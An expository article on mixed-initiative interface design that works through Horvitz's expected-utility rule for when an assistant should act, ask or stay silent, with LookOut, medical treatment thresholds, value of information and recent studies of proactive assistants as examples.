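# Mixed-initiative interaction and the decision theory of unprompted assistant action

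## What mixed-initiative interaction is and where it came from

Mixed-initiative interaction is a way of designing software so that either the person or the system can take the next step in a shared task. Most programs act only when someone clicks, types or speaks. A few, such as telephone menus that accept only the options they read out, control every step themselves. In a mixed-initiative system, the person can give orders at any point, and the system can also act without being asked, for example by opening a calendar, pointing out a mistake or asking a question.

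The hard part is deciding when the system should take the initiative. In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that an assistant should act, ask or stay silent depending on which it expects to benefit the person most, given its uncertainty about what they want. Horvitz wrote about one person at one computer. A group that shares an assistant has a further problem, because an unprompted message that helps one member is also seen by the others.

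### What counts as initiative

In its simplest sense, taking the initiative means taking the next step in a shared task or conversation without being told to. An interaction is mixed-initiative when either side may do this. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the term to 1970, when the researcher Carbonell used it to describe a teaching program that held a dialogue with students.

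*Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) illustrates mixed-initiative interaction with an automated pizza line. The system asks what size the caller wants, and the caller takes the initiative for one turn by saying he would like a sausage pizza. A rigid program would stall, but a mixed-initiative one notes the topping, takes the lead again by repeating the question about size, and later skips its question about toppings.

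There the person interrupts the machine's plan, whereas Horvitz's rule concerns a machine interrupting the person's. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, think a good assistant has to do this sometimes, and they appeal to the experience of working with someone who needs instructions for everything. In their example, a user asks for an LCD projector at nine in the morning and again at five in the afternoon. People rarely buy two projectors in a day, so a good assistant checks whether the user has forgotten the first request.

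Two essays published together in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 1999 defined mixed-initiative interaction in terms that later writers still quote. James Allen of the University of Rochester described each party contributing what it does best, with roles "opportunistically negotiated between them as the problem is being solved" (quoted in Jiang and Arkin). Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, used the phrase for methods that support "an efficient, natural interleaving of contributions by users and automated services" as they work toward a solution. Hearst (1999), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, which introduces the two essays, adds that each contribution should come at the most appropriate time. Unlike Allen's definition, Horvitz's does not require the parties to negotiate their roles. The system Horvitz built estimates what the person wants and picks an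 option, with little negotiation.

Researchers agreed much less about what initiative itself is. Traum (1997), in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, started from chess and go. Players in those games alternate strictly, but one of them often has the initiative because that player is free to pursue a plan while the other can only answer threats. Similarly, a speaker has the initiative in conversation when free to choose what to say rather than obliged to reply. This distinction is hard to apply because people answer a question and make a proposal of their own in the same turn, and almost any coherent remark is partly a reply to the one before.

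Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997), in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, thought the word "initiative" covered two things, which they called dialogue initiative (the lead in the conversation) and task initiative (the lead in the plan). Suppose a student plans to meet a seminar requirement with a course on language processing, and asks an adviser who teaches it. An adviser who just gives the name takes neither kind of initiative. An adviser who points out that the student lacks a prerequisite takes the dialogue initiative but leaves the planning to the student, and one who also recommends another course takes both. When Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns from dialogues about planning rail freight, different parties held the two kinds of initiative in about a quarter of the turns. In nearly all of those, the party labelled "system" led the conversation while the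 "manager" led the plan.

Three people labeled initiative in a tenth of the dialogues, and Chu-Carroll and Brown measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts matches due to chance. Kappa was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. By the usual convention, values above 0.8 show good agreement and values from 0.67 allow tentative conclusions. Kappa can mislead when one label dominates, as they note, and the manager held the task initiative in 96% of turns. Still, even with definitions to follow, the coders could not reliably agree on who held the initiative. Other authors defined initiative differently, for example as proposing a new goal, and Jiang and Arkin still found no consensus in 2015. They call an initiative mixed only if each side has the authority to seize it from the other, which excludes many robot systems because only the human can take over.

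Traum asked whether a participant in a dialogue needs the concept of initiative at all. TRAINS-93, a planning system he worked on, mostly chose what to say based on its obligations and goals. It answered whatever the user had raised, and worked on its own goals when nothing was outstanding. Horvitz's approach also works without a theory of initiative. It estimates whether a particular unprompted step is worth taking now, without having to decide who has the initiative.

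### Agents or direct manipulation

That estimate had been missing from the best-known argument about interfaces in the 1990s. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it in small steps. He argued that people who can see what a system is doing and predict what their next action will produce are in control of it, and can therefore answer for the result. When software acts on its own, people can no longer predict what it will do, so they lose that control and responsibility. His evidence came from cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators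 who are unsure what an automatic system will do switch it off, and so lose its help in an emergency. He also gave the example of someone who borrowed his autofocus camera during one of the debates and took almost nothing but blurred pictures, not knowing that it focused on a small area in the centre of the frame.

Shneiderman also thought that agents would miss things. One of his group's displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Some odd lines looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests made in one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks out in a tenth of a second.

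Maes replied that users had too much to look at. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only what its owner had put there. By 1997 it gave access to a network that changed by the hour, its typical user had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept rising. Maes argued that people in that position delegate. She defined a software agent as a proactive program that is fitted to one person's habits, adapts as that person's interests change, and keeps running while the person does other things. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, looked ahead through the links on the web page its user was reading and pointed out pages on subjects the user had read about before. Maes answered the complaint that users lose control by saying that she lets a car mechanic control the details of a repair and does not mind, provided that the job comes out more or less right.

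Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes insisted that an agent still needs a good direct-manipulation interface beneath it, and that users must understand the agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman welcomed clever adaptation "below the table", as long as users could still predict what the system would do. They also agreed that talking cartoon characters had not worked.

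Neither offered a way to tell a good intervention from a bad one. When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes said she worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. This is a sensible way to separate safe applications from unsafe ones, but it doesn't help an assistant decide when to act within an application, where it could be useful one minute and a nuisance the next.

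### LookOut

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed keeping the ordinary controls, adding automation on top, and having the automation evaluate each intervention before making it. Horvitz argued that designers should not use elaborate reasoning to make up for a bad interface, or leave out automation that would save real effort because the interface is already good. The demonstration was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook, the email and calendar program. According to Microsoft's page for the paper, a widely broadcast television commercial had already featured LookOut in 1998.

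When the user opens an email, LookOut's classifier uses the header, subject and body to estimate the probability that the user will want to see the calendar or make an appointment in response. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, a standard method that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature of a text. Horvitz trained the first version on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Based on the probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of stepping in, LookOut does nothing, asks whether the user wants help, or helps without asking.

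If the system goes ahead, it runs the second stage, which looks for a date and time in the message and fills in a calendar entry for the user to correct and save. This stage works out relative dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email means today. It also has rules for vaguer phrases such as "later in the week" or "grab lunch".

LookOut's interface depends on its mode. In manual mode, LookOut acts only when the user clicks a small icon at the edge of the screen. The icon can show a red check mark whenever LookOut would have stepped in, and hovering over it brings up a summary of what LookOut would have done. In the basic automated mode, LookOut opens and fills Outlook's own windows and asks questions in ordinary dialog boxes. In the "social-agent" mode, an animated character asks the questions aloud and listens for the answer. If the user says "sure"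 or "do it", LookOut creates an appointment, and if the user says "go away", the character nods and disappears. With this character, Horvitz revived the one idea that Maes and Shneiderman had agreed to reject, but the character plays no part in LookOut's decision about whether to step in.

### The twelve principles

The same paper lists twelve principles, numbered but not grouped. They fall fairly naturally under four heads.

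Only principle 1 covers whether help is worth giving. Under it, automation should offer real value over what the person could do by hand. Without LookOut, the user has to find the calendar, search for the day and type in the times and the subject. LookOut saves a modest amount of work, but it does so with every invitation. Even when it guesses wrong, the user usually ends up near the right place in the calendar.

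Five principles deal with uncertainty. A system should treat the user's goals as uncertain (2) and choose what to do by weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties together (4). It should ask when a question would settle an important doubt, while considering that it may bother the user needlessly (5). It should also make its help only as precise as the information it has allows (8), because doing less correctly is better than making an ambitious guess that the user must undo. For example, when LookOut cannot find a definite day in a message, it opens a view of the whole week. The system should also keep learning (12). If the user opens the calendar within a set time of reading an email, LookOut stores that email as a new example of one that called for scheduling.

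Two more principles concern timing. Under Principle 3, the system should consider where the user's attention is and whether a later moment would be less distracting, so LookOut gives people time to read the message first. Principle 7 is to limit the harm from bad guesses. If nobody answers LookOut's question, the character makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. It stays longer when the probability that the user wants help is high, or when the microphone picks up a "hmmm".

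The remaining four keep the user in charge. Users should be able to start and stop the service directly (6) and to complete or correct what it produces (9). The system should behave as courteously as one would expect of a benevolent assistant (10), and Horvitz's model for this is a butler. It should also remember recent exchanges so that the user can refer back to them (11), though Horvitz describes no LookOut feature that does this.

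The twelve principles would have satisfied Shneiderman only in part. They cover control well but include neither predictability nor responsibility, which are where his argument starts and ends. A system that follows principle 4 may respond differently to two emails that seem similar to the reader, because its estimate has changed slightly or because the reader is busier. A system that follows principle 12 will also change its behavior over time. Shneiderman could accept adaptation that users don't see, but LookOut's adaptation determines whether a window opens on the user's screen. The red check mark helps because a wary user can see what LookOut would have done before letting it act.

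At the end of the debate, Shneiderman had also pleaded for measurements of real people doing real tasks. Horvitz's paper reports studies of how long users read before they turn to the calendar, but it gives no error rate for the classifier and does not compare scheduling with and without LookOut. It makes a good case that an assistant can reason in this way, but does not show how much users gained from it.

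### Probability, utility and expected utility

Principle 4 is the one that can be expressed as arithmetic, which requires three ideas. Suppose a commuter is sitting beside a sleeping stranger as the train pulls into a station, and doesn't know whether it is the stranger's stop. The commuter can wake the stranger or let them sleep, but can't ask first, because asking would wake them.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is, given the evidence. If the sleeper packed away a laptop ten minutes ago, the commuter might put the chance that this is the sleeper's stop at 0.4. Horvitz writes such an estimate as p(G|E), the probability of the goal G given the evidence E. In LookOut, G is the wish to schedule something and E is the text of the email.

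A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The best outcome here can have 1 and the worst 0, with the others in between:

| | It is the sleeper's stop | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Wake the sleeper | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Leave the sleeper alone | 0 | 1 |

The commuter chooses whether to wake the sleeper, but these utilities are the sleeper's, because the sleeper misses the stop or loses the nap. Horvitz likewise has the assistant count value to the user.

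The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Waking the sleeper has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, and leaving the sleeper alone has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. This is probably the wrong station, but the commuter should still wake the sleeper because a missed stop is much worse than a spoiled nap.

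Without the laptop as evidence, the probability drops to 0.1, while the values of the nap and the stop stay the same. Waking now scores 0.63 and leaving alone scores 0.90, so the commuter should keep quiet. The two options tie at a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. LookOut works by finding such tie points for its own choices, using default utilities that the user can change.

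## The expected-utility rule for acting, asking or staying silent

The commuter on the train had two options and one uncertain fact. An assistant deciding whether to act unprompted is in the same position, except that it can usually ask first. The rule is easiest to follow if we first compare acting with staying silent, then add the option of asking.

### Acting or staying silent

Suppose an email proposes lunch on Thursday, and an assistant like LookOut could add the lunch to the reader's calendar. Adding it is A, and staying silent is ¬A (¬ means "not"). The reader either wants the entry (G) or does not (¬G). Horvitz assigns a utility to each of the four possible outcomes. The symbols below are Horvitz's, but the numbers are invented for illustration.

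| | Reader wants the entry (G) | Reader does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant adds it (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 |
| Assistant stays silent (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.3 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.8 |

The best outcome is a wanted entry that appears automatically. The worst is an unwanted one, which covers what the reader was looking at and then has to be deleted. Doing nothing has a utility of 0.3 if the reader wants the entry, because they have to make it by hand, and 0.8 if they don't, because they are content but have gained nothing.

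Writing p for the goal probability p(G|E), the expected utilities of the two options are:

eu(A|E) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A|E) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

With the numbers from the table, acting is worth p and silence is worth 0.8 − 0.5p. On a graph with p along the bottom, these are two straight lines, one rising and one falling, and they cross once. Horvitz calls the probability at the crossing p*. To find it, set the two equations equal and collect the terms:

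p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The left-hand bracket is what the reader gains from wanted help, here 0.7. The right-hand bracket is what the reader loses from unwanted help, here 0.8. Solving for p gives the threshold probability:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

In the example this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.53. The assistant should add the lunch if it thinks the reader is more likely than that to want it, and otherwise leave the calendar alone. (The same formula puts the commuter's tie point at about 0.31.)

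Medicine uses the same formula. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the two called the gain from treating a sick patient the net benefit, B, and the loss from treating a healthy one the net harm, H. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + B/H). Only the ratio of benefit to harm matters, so multiplying all four utilities by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. The short form also shows why Horvitz's first principle comes first. If help is no better than doing the job by hand even when the user wants it, B is zero or less, and no probability below certainty justifies unwelcome interruptions.

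### Asking as a third option

The assistant could also ask, "Shall I add this to your calendar?" Horvitz calls this dialog, D, and gives it two utilities of its own. Let u(D,G) be 0.85, because a reader who wants the entry gets it after a short delay, and let u(D,¬G) be 0.6, because a reader who doesn't want it only has to say no. These two numbers already include whatever the assistant does after hearing the answer. (How much an answer improves the next decision, the value of information, needs a calculation of its own.) The expected utility of asking has the familiar form:

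eu(D|E) = p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

This comes to 0.6 + 0.25p, a third line that is flatter than the line for acting. Asking is worth less than silence when p is low and less than acting when p is high, but more than both in between. At the old threshold of p = 0.53, acting and silence are each worth about 0.53, while asking is worth 0.73. Two new thresholds therefore replace the old one, the first between silence and asking and the second between asking and acting. The algebra for each is the same as before.

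Between silence and asking:

p*(¬A,D) = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]} = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.55) ≈ 0.27

Between asking and acting:

p*(D,A) = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]} = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.80

So the assistant stays silent when the probability that the user wants the entry is below about 0.27, asks when it is between there and 0.80, and acts when it is above 0.80. The people it asks include some who probably want the entry and some who probably don't. It asks the second group because a needless question would bother them less than going without help they did want.

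In medicine, a diagnostic test plays the same role as the assistant's question to the user. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a test splits the treatment threshold in two. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and if it is above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. The more likely the test is to be wrong, the narrower the range in which it is worth doing. Horvitz's version has no term for a wrong answer, though a user can give one by clicking "no" by reflex.

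### What moves the thresholds

Any change in the user's situation that alters a utility also moves the thresholds. Horvitz notes that unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task and less bad on a large screen, where it covers less, and that going without help is worse for someone in a hurry. Here is how each affects the lunch example, along with two cases in which questions become more of a nuisance.

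| Situation | Silent below | Act above | p* without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Deep in another task: u(A,¬G) falls to −0.4 and u(D,¬G) to 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| In a hurry: u(¬A,G) falls to 0 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Large screen: u(A,¬G) rises to 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Every question costs 0.1 more | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Every question costs 0.2 more | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

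(The −0.4 is allowed. It means an outcome worse than the worst one in the original table, and since only differences count, the scale can run below zero.)

A person deep in another task and a person in a hurry are both "busy", but they shift p* in opposite directions. An assistant that detects only busyness, say from fast typing, cannot determine whether to act more or less readily. It must also detect whether the user is busy with the task it could help with. Doctors' thresholds shift for similar reasons. In a survey that de Rooij and colleagues review, clinicians considered hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their answers implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient when the probability of tuberculosis was about 80%, and an unstable one, for whom waiting is dangerous, when it was 3.4%.

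The last two rows show how the range for asking disappears. Where acting and silence tie, asking has an expected utility 0.2 higher than either. Once the extra penalty for asking reaches 0.2, the two thresholds meet at the old p*, and the assistant goes straight from silence to action.

The range in which asking is best can also close when mistakes become easy to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a user's correction as another way to learn what the user wanted, and notes that acting at once may be best when corrections are easy. In the lunch example, suppose the user can remove an unwanted entry with one click, so that u(A,¬G) rises. Once it passes about 0.55, the assistant should never ask. At that point an unwanted entry is still slightly worse than a needless question, which has a utility of 0.6, but asking also delays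 everyone who wanted the entry.

### More options, and permission to use them

Assistants usually have more than three options. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants built on language models, extend Horvitz's graph to any finite number. Each option i has a utility u_i0 when the user has no need, and a slope d_i, which is how much that utility changes when the need is certain. Its expected utility is u_i0 + p × d_i, again a straight line. At each value of p the best option is the one whose line is highest, and the highest stretches together form a bent line called the upper envelope. Options i and j can swap places only where their lines cross:

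p_ij = (u_i0 − u_j0) / (d_j − d_i)

For silence and asking, this is (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.27, as found above. A crossing is a threshold only if it falls between 0 and 1 and no third line is higher at that point. The old p* of 0.53 stopped being a threshold once asking was an option, because the line for asking is higher there.

The assistant could also put a small mark on an icon, like LookOut's red check, or draft an entry that the reader can accept or ignore.

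| Option | Utility if not wanted | Utility if wanted | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.80 | 0.30 | below 0.09 |
| Show a mark | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Ask | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Offer a draft | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.91 |
| Act | 0 | 1 | above 0.91 |

As p rises, the assistant always moves to an option with a steeper line, so the order of the options depends on their slopes, not on how forward they seem. The mark and the draft are both what Tang and colleagues call "assist", help that the user can turn down, but the mark comes before the question and the draft comes after it. If designers could make the draft as unobtrusive as the question, so that it was worth 0.6 when unwanted, the draft would beat the question at every probability above zero. Much of the apparent difficulty of deciding when to ask may therefore come from a lack of good options.

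Tang and colleagues also separate what the assistant believes from what it is allowed to do. A ledger records which actions the user has authorized, on which objects, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal can alter it. The assistant first rules out any option that the ledger does not cover or whose chance of causing severe harm exceeds a set limit, and only then compares utilities. They reject the simpler method of subtracting a large penalty from the utility of unauthorized actions, because a large enough expected benefit would outweigh any fixed penalty. In the three-option lunch example, an assistant without permission to edit the calendar asks at every probability above 0.27. Even at 0.99, when it is almost certain what the reader wants, it asks because it needs permission.

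This adds to Horvitz's rule, which would let an assistant act on anything it was confident enough about. The addition matters little for a calendar entry but a lot when an assistant can send messages or spend money.

### When the probability is wrong

The thresholds assume that the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, so that when it estimates 0.7, the user has the goal about 70% of the time. LookOut's estimates could easily have been too high, because half of its first training messages were relevant to scheduling, a larger share than in most inboxes. If only one email in ten calls for scheduling, an output of 0.8 from a classifier trained on an even split corresponds to a true probability of about 0.31. The assistant would then add lunches to the calendar when it should ask first. LookOut's later training on the user's own mail would reduce this error, and a designer who knows the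 true proportion can correct for it directly.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes Gumbo, an assistant that applies Horvitz's rule with a language model supplying all the numbers. Gumbo watches the user's screen, writes statements about the user with a confidence attached to each, and uses them to generate suggestions. The researchers scored the confidences with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), for which lower is better. Statements drawn from 18 people's email scored 0.17, and statements drawn from five people's screens over several days scored 0.28. The paper calls both results calibrated, but 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by answering 0.5 every time. The scores also apply to statements such as "P4 is an employee at" a certain company, whereas the rule needs the probability that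 a suggestion is useful, which is probably harder to judge.

Most of Gumbo's error came from underconfidence, which loses less expected utility than overconfidence in the lunch example. If the true probability is 0.6 but the assistant believes it is 0.9, it acts and gets an expected utility of 0.60, when asking would have given 0.75. If the true probability is 0.9 but the assistant believes it is 0.6, it asks and gets 0.83, when acting would have given 0.90. An error loses nothing if the true and estimated probabilities lie between the same two thresholds, so a wide range for asking also protects against bad estimates. This is a fair reply to the worry about calibration, as long as the thresholds are in the right place.

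*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studied a small "critic" model that monitors an AI agent at work and steps in when it predicts failure. The threshold has the usual expected-utility form. Stepping in raises the success rate only when the chance of failure exceeds d / (r + d), where r is the fraction of failing runs it would rescue and d is the fraction of successful runs it would ruin. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic rated the failing one as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. It stepped in whenever its estimated chance of failure passed 0.6. Yet on a set of questions that require several steps of research, it left one agent's success rate unchanged at best and cut another's from 64% to 38%.

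The second agent's ratio of disruption to recovery was 7.3 to 1, which puts the threshold at about 88%, but it failed only 36% of the time when left alone. In a household-robot simulation, a pilot of 50 tasks with a different agent gave a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. That agent failed on 89% of the tasks, so the formula predicted a gain, and the best-supported method gained 2.8 points over the full 202 tasks. Correcting the critic's overconfidence did not reliably help. In the robot simulation, the uncorrected critic did better because the corrected one intervened too rarely on an agent that nearly always failed. The harm came mostly from not knowing what effect an intervention would have.

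### Where the utilities come from

A designer could ask users for their utilities. In the textbook method, the standard gamble, the user compares a guaranteed outcome with a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst one otherwise. The probability at which the user has no preference is the utility of the guaranteed outcome. Few people can name that number, so researchers usually set the probability, ask which option the user prefers, and narrow the range with each reply.

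Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, measured how much people value a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests ways to highlight a phrase. Thirteen people only imagined using the toolbar, while eight others did ten highlighting tasks with each alternative before every choice. Even for such minor help, utilities varied widely among the 21 people. Some valued a half-right suggestion, while others saw almost no use in anything short of a perfect one. The two groups also differed significantly overall, and those who had only imagined the help tended to value it less. This is a problem for any assistant that asks for preferences on the day it is installed, before people have used it. The evidence is thin, though, because only one of the 18 outcomes differed significantly by itself. Answering from experience also took two hours, compared with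 thirty minutes for answering from imagination.

Another approach builds utilities from measurable parts. Hui, Gustafson and colleagues, in *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces*, use four: the effort that help saves, the time needed to read what it offers, how much of the user's work it covers, and the clutter it adds. In their typing experiment, the cost of a pop-up box depended mainly on how opaque it was and whether it covered the letter the person had to type next. But they needed one kind of curve for half of the twelve participants and another for the rest, and they still had to weight the parts by traits such as how easily someone is distracted. Gumbo instead prompts its language model for the benefit of a suggestion, the cost of a bad one and the cost of missing a good one. This lets it start on the first day, but the evaluation didn't check these numbers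 against the users' own.

Users can change LookOut's default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz answers the objection that nobody knows the utilities by arguing that thresholds set this way "imply a deeper implicitly assumed expected-utility model". For example, someone who tells LookOut to act only above a probability of 0.8 is implicitly judging that asking instead of acting gains four times as much utility when help is unwanted as it loses when help is wanted (0.6 against 0.15 in the example).

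That judgment may be a poor one, as research on tuberculosis doctors suggests. De Rooij and colleagues report that most of these doctors say they would not treat a patient whose probability of the disease was below a threshold of 20 to 50%, while thresholds calculated from the harms and benefits are around 2 to 3%. A threshold of 20 to 50% implies that treating a sick patient does one to four times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, whereas 2 to 3% implies thirty to fifty times as much. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks roughly matched the medical literature, so the gap arose when they combined those estimates. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors weigh a death they cause more heavily than one they fail to prevent. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far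 below the 52.5% the professionals had named.

This may reflect bad arithmetic by the doctors or something missing from the formula, and the evidence does not settle which. The practical lesson for an assistant is to show users what their setting implies ("this will interrupt you needlessly about once for every four times it helps") and let them revise it. As the table of situations shows, a fixed threshold also can't adapt to circumstances. The right setting for a calm afternoon is wrong ten minutes before a deadline, and the assistant can't work out the new setting from the threshold alone.

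Even good estimates can mislead if they count the same thing twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula requires the probability and the utilities to be independent, and that doctors break this requirement when they define a disease by the events that treatment is supposed to prevent. An assistant can make the same mistake with interruption. If G means "the user would welcome help now", a busy user already has a low p, and lowering u(A,¬G) because the user is busy counts the busyness again. Gumbo runs this risk because it asks its model how likely the user is to find any value in a suggestion and then asks separately about costs. LookOut's G, a wish to schedule something, is safer because it is true or false regardless of what the assistant does.

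### One decision at a time

Horvitz's calculation treats each email as if no others were coming. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, call systems that work this way myopic, because they count only immediate gains and losses. A myopic assistant won't act now for a benefit that comes several steps later, and it won't recognize when a user is doing something only to teach it.

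Gumbo's developers found that when several suggestions passed the test at the same moment, they "would still pour through", although a fifth suggestion is worth less to someone already reading four. They added a limit of one per minute. This works, but the limit doesn't come from the rule, and it would hold back an urgent suggestion as well as a trivial one.

Unneeded help can also teach people to ignore the assistant. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a driver whose car warns of a collision every time it enters the home garage. In their model, each piece of advice the user didn't need lowers the chance of the user heeding the next one by 30%, so five in a row reduce it from 100% to about 17%. The simulated user always decides correctly in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the advice is never wrong. Over 100 decisions,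 users were correct 91% of the time with an assistant that planned ahead and kept quiet in familiar situations, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice.

Those figures come only from simulation and have not been checked against human behavior. In a wider set of runs with the same default settings, planning ahead beat constant advice by only three points, and the advantage disappeared when the simulated user also made mistakes in 20% of familiar situations. The mechanism is plausible, but how much it matters for real people is unknown.

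The defence of the rule is that its utilities can include future effects. If a needless entry today makes the reader ignore a useful one next week, then u(A,¬G) should be lower by the expected loss. Tang and colleagues do this by comparing the long-run value of the best permitted intervention with that of silence, and intervening only if the first is greater. The rule still selects the highest expected utility, but it is no longer simple. Nobody can report a long-run utility in a standard gamble, and because the future also depends on what the assistant learns, the lines on the graph may no longer be straight. Tang and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is then not guaranteed to be optimal. Gori and colleagues' more general model, in which user and assistant each plan around the other, is too hard to solve in full, so designers have to simplify it, for example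 by assuming that they already know how the user behaves. The one-shot rule with a penalty for needless interruptions seems a reasonable approximation for a calendar assistant that makes a few suggestions a day, but a much worse one for an assistant that comments all day.

### What silence costs

Treating silence as the zero point for measuring help and harm is harmless as bookkeeping, because only differences between options matter. Gumbo's equations set the value of silence to zero when the user wants nothing and subtract a penalty when the user misses useful help. The resulting threshold is the same as Horvitz's.

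Leaving out the harm of staying silent when the reader wants help is an error. Suppose the designer of the lunch assistant scores silence at 0.8 whether or not the reader wanted the entry. The probability above which acting beats silence rises from 0.53 to 0.80. Asking is never better than both alternatives, because the lines for all three options now meet at 0.80. The assistant then says nothing to a reader who is 75% likely to want help, and its designer may well regard this as caution. The doctors' reluctance to treat suggests that people make this error easily, since harm from inaction doesn't feel as if anyone caused it.

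Staying silent also lets the assistant act later, a benefit the four-outcome table leaves out. Tang and colleagues note that this makes waiting more attractive than a single decision suggests, particularly if better evidence is about to arrive. But an assistant that stays silent often learns nothing. It gets feedback when users reject bad suggestions, but not when they would have welcomed a suggestion it didn't make, so its estimates improve only for the kinds of occasion on which it already speaks. LookOut partly avoids this problem because it also learns from readers who open the calendar themselves. When an assistant fails to give a warning or suggest an idea the user never had, there is no such action to learn from. Tang and colleagues propose that, where it is safe and users have agreed, an assistant should sometimes decide at random whether to step in, so that its developers can compare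 what happens with and without help.

### One person throughout

All of these repairs keep Horvitz's 1999 assumption, reasonable at the time, that G is the goal of one person, who either has it or doesn't. If the lunch email goes to two colleagues, one may want the entry and the other may not. G is then true for one and false for the other, so a single p(G|E) cannot describe both.

Each user's utilities are also on that user's own scale. The standard gamble sets 0 and 1 at the user's worst and best outcomes. This is enough for the rule, which uses only ratios of that user's gains and losses. But the gamble does not show how one colleague's 0.7 compares with another's 0.8, so adding several people's utilities requires a further rule.

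Finally, the penalty for a needless question, 0.2 in the example, accounts only for the attention of the person the assistant was trying to help. In a shared conversation, everyone else reads the question too, but the table doesn't include their time.

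## What a question is worth

In the lunch example, the two utilities for asking already included whatever the assistant did with the answer. That is enough for one fixed question. But an assistant that can choose between several questions, or must decide whether to ask another, needs to work out how much each answer would help. Credit for this method, which is older than software assistants, usually goes to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* and Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*.

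### The value of an answer

Suppose a user tells an assistant to book "the usual place" for a team dinner, and two venues fit the description. Going by past bookings, the assistant gives the first venue a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Booking the right venue has a utility of 10, and booking the wrong one 0. If the assistant books now, it should choose the first venue, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks first and the user answers reliably, it will book the right venue, for a utility of 10, so the answer is worth 10 − 7 = 3.

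The value of information is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. The assistant should ask only if this value exceeds the utility lost by asking. In the lunch example, when adding the entry and staying silent have equal expected utility, a reliable answer adds about 0.37, and the delay and bother of asking subtract about 0.17 on average. The difference is the 0.20 advantage that asking had at that point.

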